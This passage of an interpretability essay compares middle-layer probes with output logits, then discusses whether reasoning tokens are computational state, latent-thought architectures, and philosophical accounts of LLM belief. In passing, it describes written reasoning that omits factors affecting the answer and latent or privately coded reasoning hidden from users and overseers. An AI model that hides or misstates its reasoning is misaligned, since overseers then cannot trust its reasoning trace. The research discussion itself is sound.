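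A yes-or-no question is also the most favourable case for the logits, because two tokens already represent the two answers, while many properties have no corresponding pair of tokens.

### What training adds to a probe

The probe and the margin read different layers, but only the probe is trained for the task. It learns from labelled examples and can use any direction in a hidden state, whereas the margin uses the one direction determined by the unembedding rows of YES and NO. A gap between the two could therefore come from the probe's training even if every layer contained the same information.

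The layer-by-layer results of Villuri and colleagues suggest that much of it does. In the 0.6B model, the probe's AUC rose through the middle layers and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onward. If it stays there to the end, a linear probe on the final hidden state would also score about 0.95, and so, by linear algebra, would one on the full logit vector. The 0.076 would then be mostly the difference between a trained reader and an untrained one. (The probe behind the 0.964 also read a later position, the answer token itself. This probably matters little, as Villuri and colleagues describe the same levelling-off for both positions they probed.)

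Grammar is harder to judge from the logits, because a model reading a sentence does not choose between "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". Researchers usually measure its grasp of grammar by the probability it gives to the sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compared this measure with a linear probe. They trained the probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on collections that linguists compiled, which include pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

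For Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of pairs, and the model gave it higher probability in 75%. When any grammatical sentence could be compared with any ungrammatical one, the AUC was 0.79 for the probe and 0.58 for probability. The probe also beat probability on two other English collections. It did worse at telling plausible sentences such as "The actor won the award" from implausible ones such as "The actor won the battle", so it had not just learned to detect anything odd. Even within grammar, probability sometimes beat the probe, as it did in all six models on pairs that tested ellipsis, the omission of words that the reader can supply.

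That is good evidence that hidden states distinguish grammaticality from probability, but weaker evidence that the logits do not. A sentence's probability uses only the score of the actual next word at each position, relative to the other scores, and averages the results into a single number. That number also doesn't measure grammar, since a correct sentence about an unusual event may well be less probable than "The key to the cabinets are on the table," which contains a common mistake. A fair comparison would train a probe on the logits with the same damaged sentences.

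The results by layer are mixed. Single-layer probes generally worked best on middle layers. But when Wang and colleagues limited a probe to a small set of individual activations from across all layers, it used especially many from the last one.

Labelled examples can also teach a probe the researcher's definitions. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, sorted requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation and whether they change anything in the world. Probes on four models' hidden states before the reply got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words. But by the researchers' rules, "find a hotel" does not count as changing anything, even if the user means to book one. The probes could learn such conventions from 1,600 labelled requests,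 while the prompt for the verbal answers had four examples.

Their controls did rule out the simple explanation that the probes were only picking up on the wording of the requests. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number asked for, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 percentage points or more. The categories were therefore easier to read from the hidden states than from the words, but this comparison does not show whether they were also easier to read from the hidden states than from the logits.

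Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, also compare hidden states with what models write. They tested whether models recognise unsolvable mathematics problems, using 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions with missing or contradictory information. One probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model's written reasoning would treat it as solvable.

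In all seven models, the probes predicted the written verdict better than whether the problem was actually solvable, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.94 compared with 0.66 to 0.87. Hints that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the verdict probe's reading. With one such hint, only the verdict reading changed in 55% of cases for Gemma 4 31B, and only the solvability reading changed in 8%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that when a model invents a solution, its hidden states often still indicate that none exists. They may be right, but they took the hidden states from the written reasoning, so a classifier given only the text might find some of the same signs. They also compare their probes with a written verdict rather than with the logits, so the result doesn't show what the logits contain.

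Villuri and colleagues ran such a text-only control on models that wrote out conclusions instead of judging them. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than probes of the hidden states did. For the 4B model, with careful marking, the text features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are recognizable from the text alone. Marking answers by matching keywords made the problem worse, because the labels then partly reflected the wording, and a probe could predict them from the wording alone.

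A fair test of middle layers would therefore train the same kind of probe on a middle layer and on the full logits, at the same position and with the same labels. It would choose the layer without using the test questions, test on new kinds of problem, and include a classifier that uses only the text. It would also either fit any cut-off for both probes or leave cut-offs out of the score. In the Apple study of image questions, which came close to this design, several hundred logits did nearly as well as the best hidden layer on most properties.

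### Asking another model to describe the activations

A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Some researchers instead give the activations of one model, the target, to a second language model, the verbaliser, and ask it about them in ordinary language. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verbaliser's answers contain any information about the target that we could not learn from the target's input.

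Li and colleagues studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation at one token into the verbaliser's own forward pass, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations at all tokens. A typical test gives the target a text about a country and asks the verbaliser for the country's currency. As a control, they gave a model the original text and the question, with no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control answered 64% of questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the control did better than both methods.

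They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most question types. So a verbaliser could do well on these tests by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games and trained only the target on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but both verbalisers scored zero. When the researchers instead shuffled ordinary attributes among the people, LIT also did poorly, and the verbalisers' answers matched the original, stereotyped pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbaliser knew the invented people. It gave "correct" answers in 12% to 50% of cases, although the target did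 not know these facts. Guessing accounts for some of these answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but probably not for the highest scores.

Verbalisers have the same problem as powerful probes, but to a greater degree, because a language model adds far more information of its own than a linear probe does. The tests show that verbalisers are unreliable, at least at around 8B parameters, but they don't show that the activations contain nothing beyond the input. The target must have used information about the invented people somewhere in its layers to answer questions about them.

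### Which findings need hidden-layer access

Correcting the always-yes result hardly requires the hidden layers, since anyone who can see the YES and NO scores can do it. In the larger models, the hidden layers add little beyond those scores. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 logic trials wrong. The probe was right on 52 of those but wrong on about 30 that the model got right, a net gain of about 22 trials. At 8B, the confidence interval for the gap between probe and margin barely excludes zero.

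Villuri and colleagues suggest that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the logits, but a wrong cut-off cannot explain the 40% gap in factual knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every answer's score would leave $K$ unchanged. The extra ranking ability must come from the probe's training, from other directions in the hidden state, or from the middle layers. Only a probe trained on the logits could distinguish these explanations, and the same test would be needed for grammar.

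Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, compares hidden states and outputs more evenly, because neither of his scores is trained on right answers. He put 2,256 factual questions to four models and looked at near misses, where a model answered wrongly but picked the right answer from a list of options. For each possible answer, he averaged the hidden states of the questions to which the model gave that answer. He ranked the possible answers by how close their averages were to the hidden state of a new question, at a layer between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. For comparison, he also ranked them by the model's output probabilities.

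The right answer's rank distinguished near misses from real ignorance about equally well whether it was taken from the hidden states or the outputs. The AUCs were 0.75 to 0.82 for the hidden states and 0.77 to 0.82 for the outputs, with the outputs slightly better in three of the four models. The model's confidence in its own reply did much worse, at 0.49 to 0.66. Someone who compared the hidden states only with that confidence would have concluded that the middle layers held more knowledge than the outputs.

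Rana's other experiments do require hidden-layer access. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions whose hidden state was nearest to the point for the model's own answer jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. For wrongly answered questions, he then shifted the hidden state by the difference between the right answer's point and the wrong one's. Shifts made before the jump corrected at most 1% of answers in any model. Shifts near the end of the network corrected 83% to 97%, while random shifts of the same size produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. The final logits contain about as much evidence of a near miss as layer 15 does, but they do not show at which layer the answer formed or at which layers a change would still alter it.

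## When an output token becomes an input again

Choosing a token discards most of what the final hidden state contains, and the next forward pass starts from that token. In the toy model, a routine that always takes the most probable token returns A for both the state h = (2, −1) and the state h′ = (4, −3), which has logits (4, −3, 1). The first state gives C a probability of 0.26 and the second only 0.05, but nobody could detect this difference from the token alone.

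If the toy model uses one table as both its embedding and its unembedding, as GPT-2 does, A's row is (1, 0) in both. After re-embedding, the new position therefore starts from (1, 0) whether the previous pass ended at (2, −1) or at (4, −3). If the re-embedded token were the only link between passes, a language model would lose nearly everything it had computed each time it produced a token.

### How much one token can carry

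With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token can carry at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to almost 4,000 times as many. A typical token carries far less than its limit. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the uncertainty in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token predictions. The median was 1.74 nats (about 2.5 bits) on web text and 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) in the model's own chat answers. At half of the positions in those answers, anyone with the model and the preceding text could therefore predict the token almost perfectly. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, that person learns nothing from seeing it.

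The token is still useful because it moves a result from the top of the network to the bottom. In a 40-layer model, attention in layer 31 uses keys and values computed from the states that enter layer 31 at earlier positions. A result that first appears in the output of layer 30 can therefore reach later positions only from layer 31 upward, which leaves ten layers to work on it. Once the model writes the result as a token, all 40 layers can work on it. In the arithmetic example with Opus 4.5, the answer topped the J-lens list only in the final layers, which left almost no layers for another step. After writing "49", the model could begin the next calculation at the first layer.

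Generating text also makes existing information easier to extract. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in a caption, then compared how its hidden states grouped the captions with how a vision model grouped the matching pictures. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.184 for the hidden state averaged over the prompt and 0.410 for the average over 128 generated positions. The model had only the caption and its weights, so the improvement came from processing rather than new information about the picture. The average over generated positions also scored higher than any single one of them, so the content was spread across many tokens' hidden states.

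### What later tokens read besides the text

People often say that only the text survives from one token to the next. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* had thought that a model generates each turn's response entirely separately. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) make the claim more carefully in *State over Tokens*. They write of the token sequence that "Nothing else persists", but add that the model could recompute everything in the key-value cache from the tokens.

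The claim is false as a description of what normally happens in the computer, because attention in every layer also reads the cache. The toy states (2, −1) and (4, −3) would not be in the cache, but in a real model the middle-layer states that led to them would usually have differed too, and attention at later tokens can read those. So a difference that doesn't show in the chosen token may still affect the next token.

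The claim is correct as far as information is concerned, because the tokens and the weights determine everything in the cache, apart from rounding. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that models produced the same text with and without a cache when they always took the most probable token. For Gemma 3 4B, the cache takes up 136 KB per token. Software can instead store one 5 KB residual-stream vector per token and recompute the keys and values exactly, while the token's index would fit in three bytes. That paper calls the residual stream the sole carrier of information, and Levy and colleagues say the same of the tokens. These claims are compatible, because one can compute the stream from the tokens and, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed, normally recover the tokens from the stream.

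If the cache is deleted, the next token still depends on the middle layers, because the software has to recompute the same middle-layer results to produce it.

Nothing in the layers therefore marks whether a token came from the sampler or from a person. Chat systems put markers around each speaker's turn, but many also let a user or researcher write part of the model's turn (a prefill). If the prefilled word is the one the sampler would have picked, every activation from that position on is the same. A model can still detect a word it would not have produced, but only from how the word fits the rest of the text.

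Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that leading models distinguish their own earlier output from inserted text better than chance, sometimes from superficial cues such as style. G. and Lindsey found that models are also much more certain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question.

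### Accepting a planted word

An experiment at Anthropic shows that altering earlier activations can change what a model says about a later word. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and Lindsey (2026) describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model normally said the word was an accident.

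In other trials, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, before the planted word. The model was then more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect appeared in layers slightly above the middle of the network. Adding a vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did adding the matching vector after the planted word, at the tokens of the question.

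The text was the same with and without the vector, so the altered activations must have caused the difference in the model's reply. If the software had thrown away the cache and recomputed it from the text alone, the effect would have disappeared. Middle-layer activations at earlier positions can therefore affect the reply independently of the text, even though the text fully determines them in normal use.

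It is harder to say what the model consulted. Lindsey argues that it checks what it had earlier intended to say. But adding a vector for "bread" to the activations for a sentence might make bread seem relevant to that sentence, and the model could then find the word likely without consulting any intention. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, which guards against the vector overwriting the text but not against this subtler change. Lindsey also allows that the model may draw on anything between the raw input and a finished intention.

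In another of Lindsey's experiments, models had to report concepts injected into their activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated it with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and found that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. Detecting that something is unusual would not explain the planted-word result, because that effect depended on the vector matching the word.

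G. and Lindsey avoided artificial vectors by exchanging real cache entries in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model answered a prompt such as "Think of a food" and was then asked to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When the answer began with a planted "Haggis is", the model gave "prefilled" a high probability. The researchers then replaced the keys and values at the user's words with those from the prompt "Describe haggis", leaving the answer's own activations untouched. Across five such pairs of prompts, the probability of "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight pairs tested, the reverse exchange could make the model report that an answer it had generated itself was prefilled.

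G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's words and compares the answer with it. A simpler possibility is that the model just checks whether the answer fits the question, since the cache entries for "Describe haggis" contain the word "haggis". Either way, the model's judgement of its own output depends on stored middle-layer results.

### Reasoning tokens as the state of a computation

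Levy and colleagues focus mainly on the tokens that a model writes before its final answer. They argue that these tokens are the state of a computation, not a report on it. They compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write down partial results and reminders, perhaps in a private code, and most of the thinking in between would not appear on the board.

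They illustrate this with a program for the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and writes 42 next. It needs those five numbers to calculate 42, but they do not show how it does so. Another program could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. The "15" stands for 5 because the program treats it as 5 when calculating later numbers.

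However, a token can be both state and report. The "14" in the first record is needed for the next step and also correctly states an intermediate result, though it leaves out the procedure. Levy and colleagues cite findings that written reasoning sometimes omits factors that affected the answer, and that models trained to write irrelevant reasoning can still answer correctly. These findings are good reasons not to trust the text as a full explanation, but they do not show that it never describes the computation. Levy and colleagues also suggest that training on human language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary meanings.

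Some evidence also counts against the tokens' role as state. Levy and colleagues say that changing the state will change the later computation, yet they also cite studies in which models did not use details of their own reasoning text. A detail that the model does not use does not function as state. To find out whether a particular token does, we have to change it and see whether the answer changes, as Harding does with activations.

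If reasoning tokens serve as the model's state, they are internal in how they are used. When they are also hidden from users and have no training target, the only remaining reason to call them external is their position at the network's output. Lindsey draws the boundary at the sampled tokens for a different reason. A model's description of its own state counts as introspection only if the state affects the description without passing through those tokens. Otherwise, the model could infer the state by reading its own words, as any other reader could.

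### Notebooks and inner speech

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some things outside the head are part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it. According to Clark and Chalmers, the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it counts as one of his beliefs. They emphasise that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.

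A model's text is more available to it than Otto's notebook is to Otto, because every pass takes the text as input, up to a maximum length. It is less certain that the text meets the condition of trust, since models sometimes reject a planted word as not their own. Clark and Chalmers also mention a further condition, that the entry is there because Otto accepted it earlier, though they leave open whether this is necessary. That condition would exclude a word planted by a user, even if the sampler would have picked the same word and the activations are identical. Whether a token is part of the model's own thinking would then depend on the token's history, which probing those activations could not reveal.

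Levy and colleagues point out that people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, while a model depends entirely on its tokens. Otto's remaining memories do not come from his notebook, and he could not restore them by reading it, whereas a model can rebuild all of its stored middle-layer results from the text.

Inner speech may be a better comparison for a hidden chain of thought, since it consists of words that nobody else hears. A person who silently says a word usually still has the thought that led to it, and a model similarly keeps earlier activations in its cache. But people can usually tell a word they have thought from one they have heard, whereas words the model sampled and words someone else inserted enter it through the same embedding.

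The comparison with Otto gives no independent reason to treat tokens as internal. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of how he uses it, so someone who thinks location matters will reject the argument for both Otto and the model.

### Designs that skip the token

Developers have also built models that can reason without turning every step into a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". At some steps, the model uses its final hidden state as the next input vector instead of a row of the embedding, which is possible because the two have the same length. With this method, the toy model would start its next pass from (2, −1) or (4, −3), so its next input would preserve the difference between the two states. After a few of these latent thoughts, the model returns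 to generating tokens.

Nobody knows what a good latent thought looks like, so training cannot set a target for it. Instead, training begins with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent thoughts, one stage at a time. If the steps are $s_1,\dots,s_M$ and the question is $x$, the error at stage $k$ is

$$\mathcal L_k=-\log p\big(s_{k+1},\dots,s_M\mid h_k,x\big)$$

where $h_k$ is the latent thought that precedes the remaining steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this as learning to compress the removed steps into $h_k$. The original paper explicitly denies that the objective encourages compression, and the formula supports the denial, because it rewards anything that helps predict the later steps.

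A less drastic option is to feed back a mixture of embedding rows, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens:

$$v=\sum_i p_i\,e_i$$

In the toy model, h gives the mixture (0.96, 0.29) and h′ gives (1.00, 0.05), while the single token A gives (1, 0) in both cases. The mixture therefore shows that C was a serious candidate for h but hardly one for h′, although it always lies between the vectors of ordinary tokens.

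Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times over the hidden states at all positions before they produce any logits. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares what written chain of thought and latent methods can compute. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, since the additions in each round do not depend on one another. In the paper's construction, a written chain of thought handles one operation per token, while Coconut or a looped model can carry out a whole round at once if the network is large enough. However, random token choices let a model with a written chain of thought estimate the number of solutions to some problems that a deterministic latent method cannot feasibly count.

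Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe an idealised network in which the same intermediate result can be either a token or a hidden state. The network simulates a simple machine, running L of the machine's steps for each token it writes. With L = 1, it writes every step as a token. With L = 10, it writes only every tenth state, and the nine in between stay in the layers with the same content and the same role in later steps. Zhou and Lu therefore call written and latent reasoning "two placements of the same general-purpose computation". Their proof assumes that the cache already holds suitable values at the start, and it does not show that training would produce such a network.

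Like a token, the vector that Coconut feeds back is the output of one pass and the input of the next. But users do not see it, training sets no target for it, and the entire network processes it. It is therefore an internal state by access, supervision and use, and also by position if the loop counts as part of the system. In ordinary generation, only the unembedding uses the final hidden state. In Coconut, the same vector has a different role because it goes back through every layer.

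Other models, such as the Latent Recurrent Transformer, feed both the chosen token and the previous final hidden state into each new position. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this model with latent thoughts. Without them, a 16-layer version had a prediction error of 0.798 bits per byte, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary transformer of the same depth and 0.798 for one twice as deep. The recurrent model generates text almost as fast as the ordinary 16-layer one, but its training takes an average of two passes over each text. The unembedding and the next pass both use its final hidden state, so that state is both the source of the output and an ordinary working state.

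*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement. The model generates its thoughts as tokens, compresses them into vectors and adds these to the inputs that follow, but the tokens are never added to the text. Like outputs, the tokens have training targets, although nothing outside the model uses them. On school mathematics problems, this model answered 42% correctly, compared with 61% for a written chain of thought. Coconut scored 33%, no better than the 34% of a model that answered directly, so the greater capacity of a latent thought did not help on these problems. All of these models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

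### Whether models use their latent thoughts

A vector can hold far more information than a token without holding anything the model needs. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested this in chess. A model based on Qwen3-14B first learned to write a five-part explanation before choosing a move. Kshirsagar then replaced each of the first two parts with two latent thoughts, and afterward trained the model with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, using a reward that depended on making a legal move. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%.

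To test whether the four latent thoughts mattered, Kshirsagar interfered with them on 100 chess positions, before and after reinforcement learning. The rate for undisturbed thoughts after training was 58% in this run, because of small numerical differences.

| What fills the four thought positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
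| One fixed average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding of the same length | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The average vector contains nothing about the specific board, yet the model made as many legal moves with it as with its own thoughts. Only zeros caused a collapse, but the model had never received such an input in training, so the collapse is weak evidence about what the thoughts contained. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests after reinforcement learning with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts had a small but statistically reliable negative effect, while replacing them still had no measurable effect on legality.

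The latent thoughts also varied very little from board to board. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, though a small difference between vectors could still carry information about the board. At layer 28, the J-lens could identify the next piece to be named in ordinary written explanations about 94% of the time, but it returned mostly incoherent tokens for the latent thoughts. By Harding's test for use, the thoughts fail to represent the features of the board that make a move legal. They are internal by access, use and supervision, yet they seem to represent less about the game than a written "Qe5" would.

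Random vectors did change some individual moves, but they did not make the moves less legal overall. The model chose the same move with random vectors as with its own thoughts on 82% of boards before reinforcement learning and on 91% after it.

The result comes from one training run of one model. Three of the five parts of the explanation were still in words, so the model could have done the necessary work in those parts. It may also have had little chess reasoning to store, since it found the best move only 9–10% of the time, about the same as choosing legal moves at random.

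Kshirsagar compares the result with Switch, another latent-reasoning model, which its developers tested on mathematics problems. Replacing its latent vectors with random ones of the same size lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, skipping them lowered it by 19, and setting them to zero reduced it from 100% to 33%. The developers concluded that Switch relies on its latent steps. They tested only problems that the undisturbed model solved, so any disturbance could only lower the score, but the loss from random vectors is still larger than any loss in the chess model. Latent thoughts may matter more in mathematics, or in models that cannot do the same work in words.

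## Whether representation-based interpretations need to privilege middle layers

The latent thoughts in Kshirsagar's chess model suggest that a state can be internal in most senses and represent very little. Philosophers who look inside networks for beliefs, desires and intentions still rely mainly on experiments with hidden layers. They take a representation-based approach, ascribing such states to a network because of vehicles inside it. Interpretationists ascribe them if doing so best explains and predicts the network's behaviour. A critic can object that the representation-based approach depends on an unexplained preference for the middle of the network.

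### The objection step by step

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are a natural target. They write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the text a model produces is not their main interest. Their hypothesis is that a model's activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions, so that an activation can be true or false depending on how the world is. The critic's objection to such a view can be reconstructed in five steps:

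1. A representation-based interpretation ascribes beliefs to a network because of vehicles inside it, not because of its behaviour alone.
2. The logits are outputs, and outputs are behaviour.
3. So the vehicles must come before the logits.
4. Nothing principled separates the logits from the states just before them.
5. So the interpretation depends on an arbitrary choice of layer.

The claim that no principled difference separates intermediate activations from outputs has good mathematical support. In the toy model, the final hidden state is (2, −1) and the logit vector is (2, −1, 1), and anyone who has one can compute the other. It would therefore be odd to treat the hidden state as a belief and the logits as only behavior.

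But if small steps between neighbouring states never matter, the same reasoning applies at every layer back to the embedding, which is just a row in a lookup table. Nobody ascribes beliefs to such a row, so small steps must be able to add up to a real difference. The mathematics also covers only the last step, so a critic who is right about the final hidden state has not yet shown anything about the middle layers.

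A defender could therefore give up the final hidden state and keep the rest, but would then have to decide where the output stage begins. The evidence on this pointed to anywhere from layer 20 to layer 40 of a 40-layer model. It may be better to question the earlier steps of the argument.

### If only the token is behaviour

One could deny that the logits are behaviour, since they have no effect outside the computer until the sampler picks a token. If only the token is behaviour, the logits are another internal vehicle of representation, and a representation-based interpretation can use them without relying on earlier layers.

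This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's view, which contrasts activations with the text a model produces, not with the scores behind it. They also suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the language model, while questions about action are primarily about the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it. On that division, the chatbot does not act until it writes a token. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, place the start of behaviour even later, though they are critics of the representation-based approach. For them, a model's behaviour consists of its moves in a conversation, such as assertions and challenges, and its use of tools.

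Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein are less clear on this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They write that language models simply output probability distributions over tokens. Their condition of use requires a belief to help determine "what probability distribution to output", or what text to produce if someone generates text from the distribution. The logits are still a candidate for belief if beliefs are supposed to explain the text, but the distribution can hardly be a belief if it is the thing to be explained.

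A drawback of counting the logits as internal is that representation-based theorists and interpretationists would then sometimes be describing the same numbers, because the logits also describe how the model is disposed to behave. With the sampler at its standard setting, a probability of 0.71 for A is the toy model's disposition to write A. An interpretationist who ascribes beliefs on the basis of dispositions can use that number without looking at any layer. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the scores of the model that always answered YES still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. A representation-based theorist could call this an internal distinction, and an interpretationist could call it a difference in how disposed the model is to say yes.

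Fred Dretske's theory of meaning suggests a way to distinguish the logits from the layers. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) uses the theory to argue that an intelligent system must respond to its internal states because of what they mean. For example, a certain brain state might reliably occur when fruit is hanging overhead. An animal that raises its arm in this state gets to eat, so over time the state comes to control the arm because it indicates fruit. On Dretske's view, this makes the state a representation of fruit. Grzankowski thinks the meaning comes from outside the system when an engineer builds the link between the state and the action, as in a thermostat or an ordinary computer program.

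Applied to a language model, this view distinguishes the links that training shapes from the one that programmers designed, where the critic sees no difference. Training shapes every link up to the logits, including the unembedding matrix, but programmers wrote the sampler that turns the logits into a token. On this view, the final hidden state can therefore have a meaning that the network acquired by learning, even though the network did not learn how the logits determine the token.

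The line is principled but not very stable. If developers left the unembedding at its random starting values and trained only the layers, the last learned link would be one step earlier. The line also separates two vectors that carry the same information. It gives no reason to favour the middle of the network, because the last hidden state is on the same side of the line as all the other hidden states.

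### Many consumers or one

Another argument for privileging the middle layers is that more processes use their states. Replacing the representation of France with that of China in Claude's middle layers changed the answers to several questions, whereas changing one logit only makes one token more or less likely.

A state can represent something even if it has only one consumer, as with the neurons that trigger a frog's attempt to catch prey. The number of consumers matters more for belief, because people use the same belief for many purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that believes umbrellas help keep people dry. A user who is about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for the sentence about umbrellas towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper,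 that is evidence that it was using the belief.

The same change should also affect a packing list or a story about a storm. Raising the logit of "newspaper" would change only the answer to the first question, unless the model wrote "newspaper" and its later text depended on that word.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, where the model combines the tag with other information to produce its output. The logits do not fit this description, because the model has no later step in which to combine them with anything. The final hidden state has nearly the same problem, since only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it. This is a better reason for excluding both states than their position, and it applies whether or not they differ from each other.

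Counting how many later steps can use a state does not single out the middle layers. That number falls gradually with depth, and some middle-layer states may serve only one narrow purpose. More later steps can use a written token than any hidden state, because every layer at every later position can draw on it. If a model writes "this claim is false" in its reasoning and relies on those words later, the words are a tag that the model combines with other information. They fail Herrmann and Levinstein's test only because they are not inside the network. This way of counting therefore justifies preferring many middle-layer states to the logits, but it would also justify preferring some output tokens to both.

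### Criteria that mention no layer

Proponents of representation-based interpretations can avoid privileging any layer by specifying what a representation or belief has to do and accepting any state that does it. Most of the criteria they have proposed can be read this way. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from existing theories, none of which refers to depth: the state must carry information about the world, help to cause the system's behaviour, figure in reasoning that follows familiar patterns, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and have emerged from some process of selection.

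The test for causal influence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* would also work at any layer. The paper's earlier version illustrates the test with an imagined change to a single number that encodes the colour of a square in Othello.

But Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. So even on their account, a discovery about hidden layers could not by itself settle whether a model has beliefs.

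Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, all matters of degree, for counting a model's internal state as a belief. Accuracy requires the state to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity requires the same method of reading it to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on it the way a believer relies on a belief.

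An output can meet these standards to a surprising degree. Suppose a prompt asks whether a sentence is true, and a researcher subtracts the logit of "False" from the logit of "True". A capable model's margin will usually favor the correct answer on settled facts. Its coherence has to be tested, as it was for the probes that failed on negated sentences. The margin also looks uniform, because the researcher reads it the same way for cities and numbers.

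The logit of "True" fails the use criterion, for the reason already given. It is also informative only when the prompt is a question about truth. In the middle of a recipe, it mostly reflects how likely that word is to come next, though the model may still need to track whether the oven is hot.

These standards do not tie beliefs to one depth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for truth work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a method that checked the right layer for each kind of sentence would still satisfy uniformity, even if the beliefs were in different layers. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation.

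Their main reason for looking inside a model is practical. An economist can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A language model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it, but researchers can read and change every number inside the model. This reason has weakened since 2024, because models now also act by running code and sending e-mail, which gives interpreters far more behaviour to work with.

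Work on intentions comes closer to the output. Friedman and Duede describe a study in which the philosopher Iwan Williams considers two kinds of state. Function vectors capture the task that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. Output features, which researchers find in a simplified copy of the model, directly affect the logits of particular tokens. For instance, when a model plans a rhyming couplet, these features are involved in choosing the final word.

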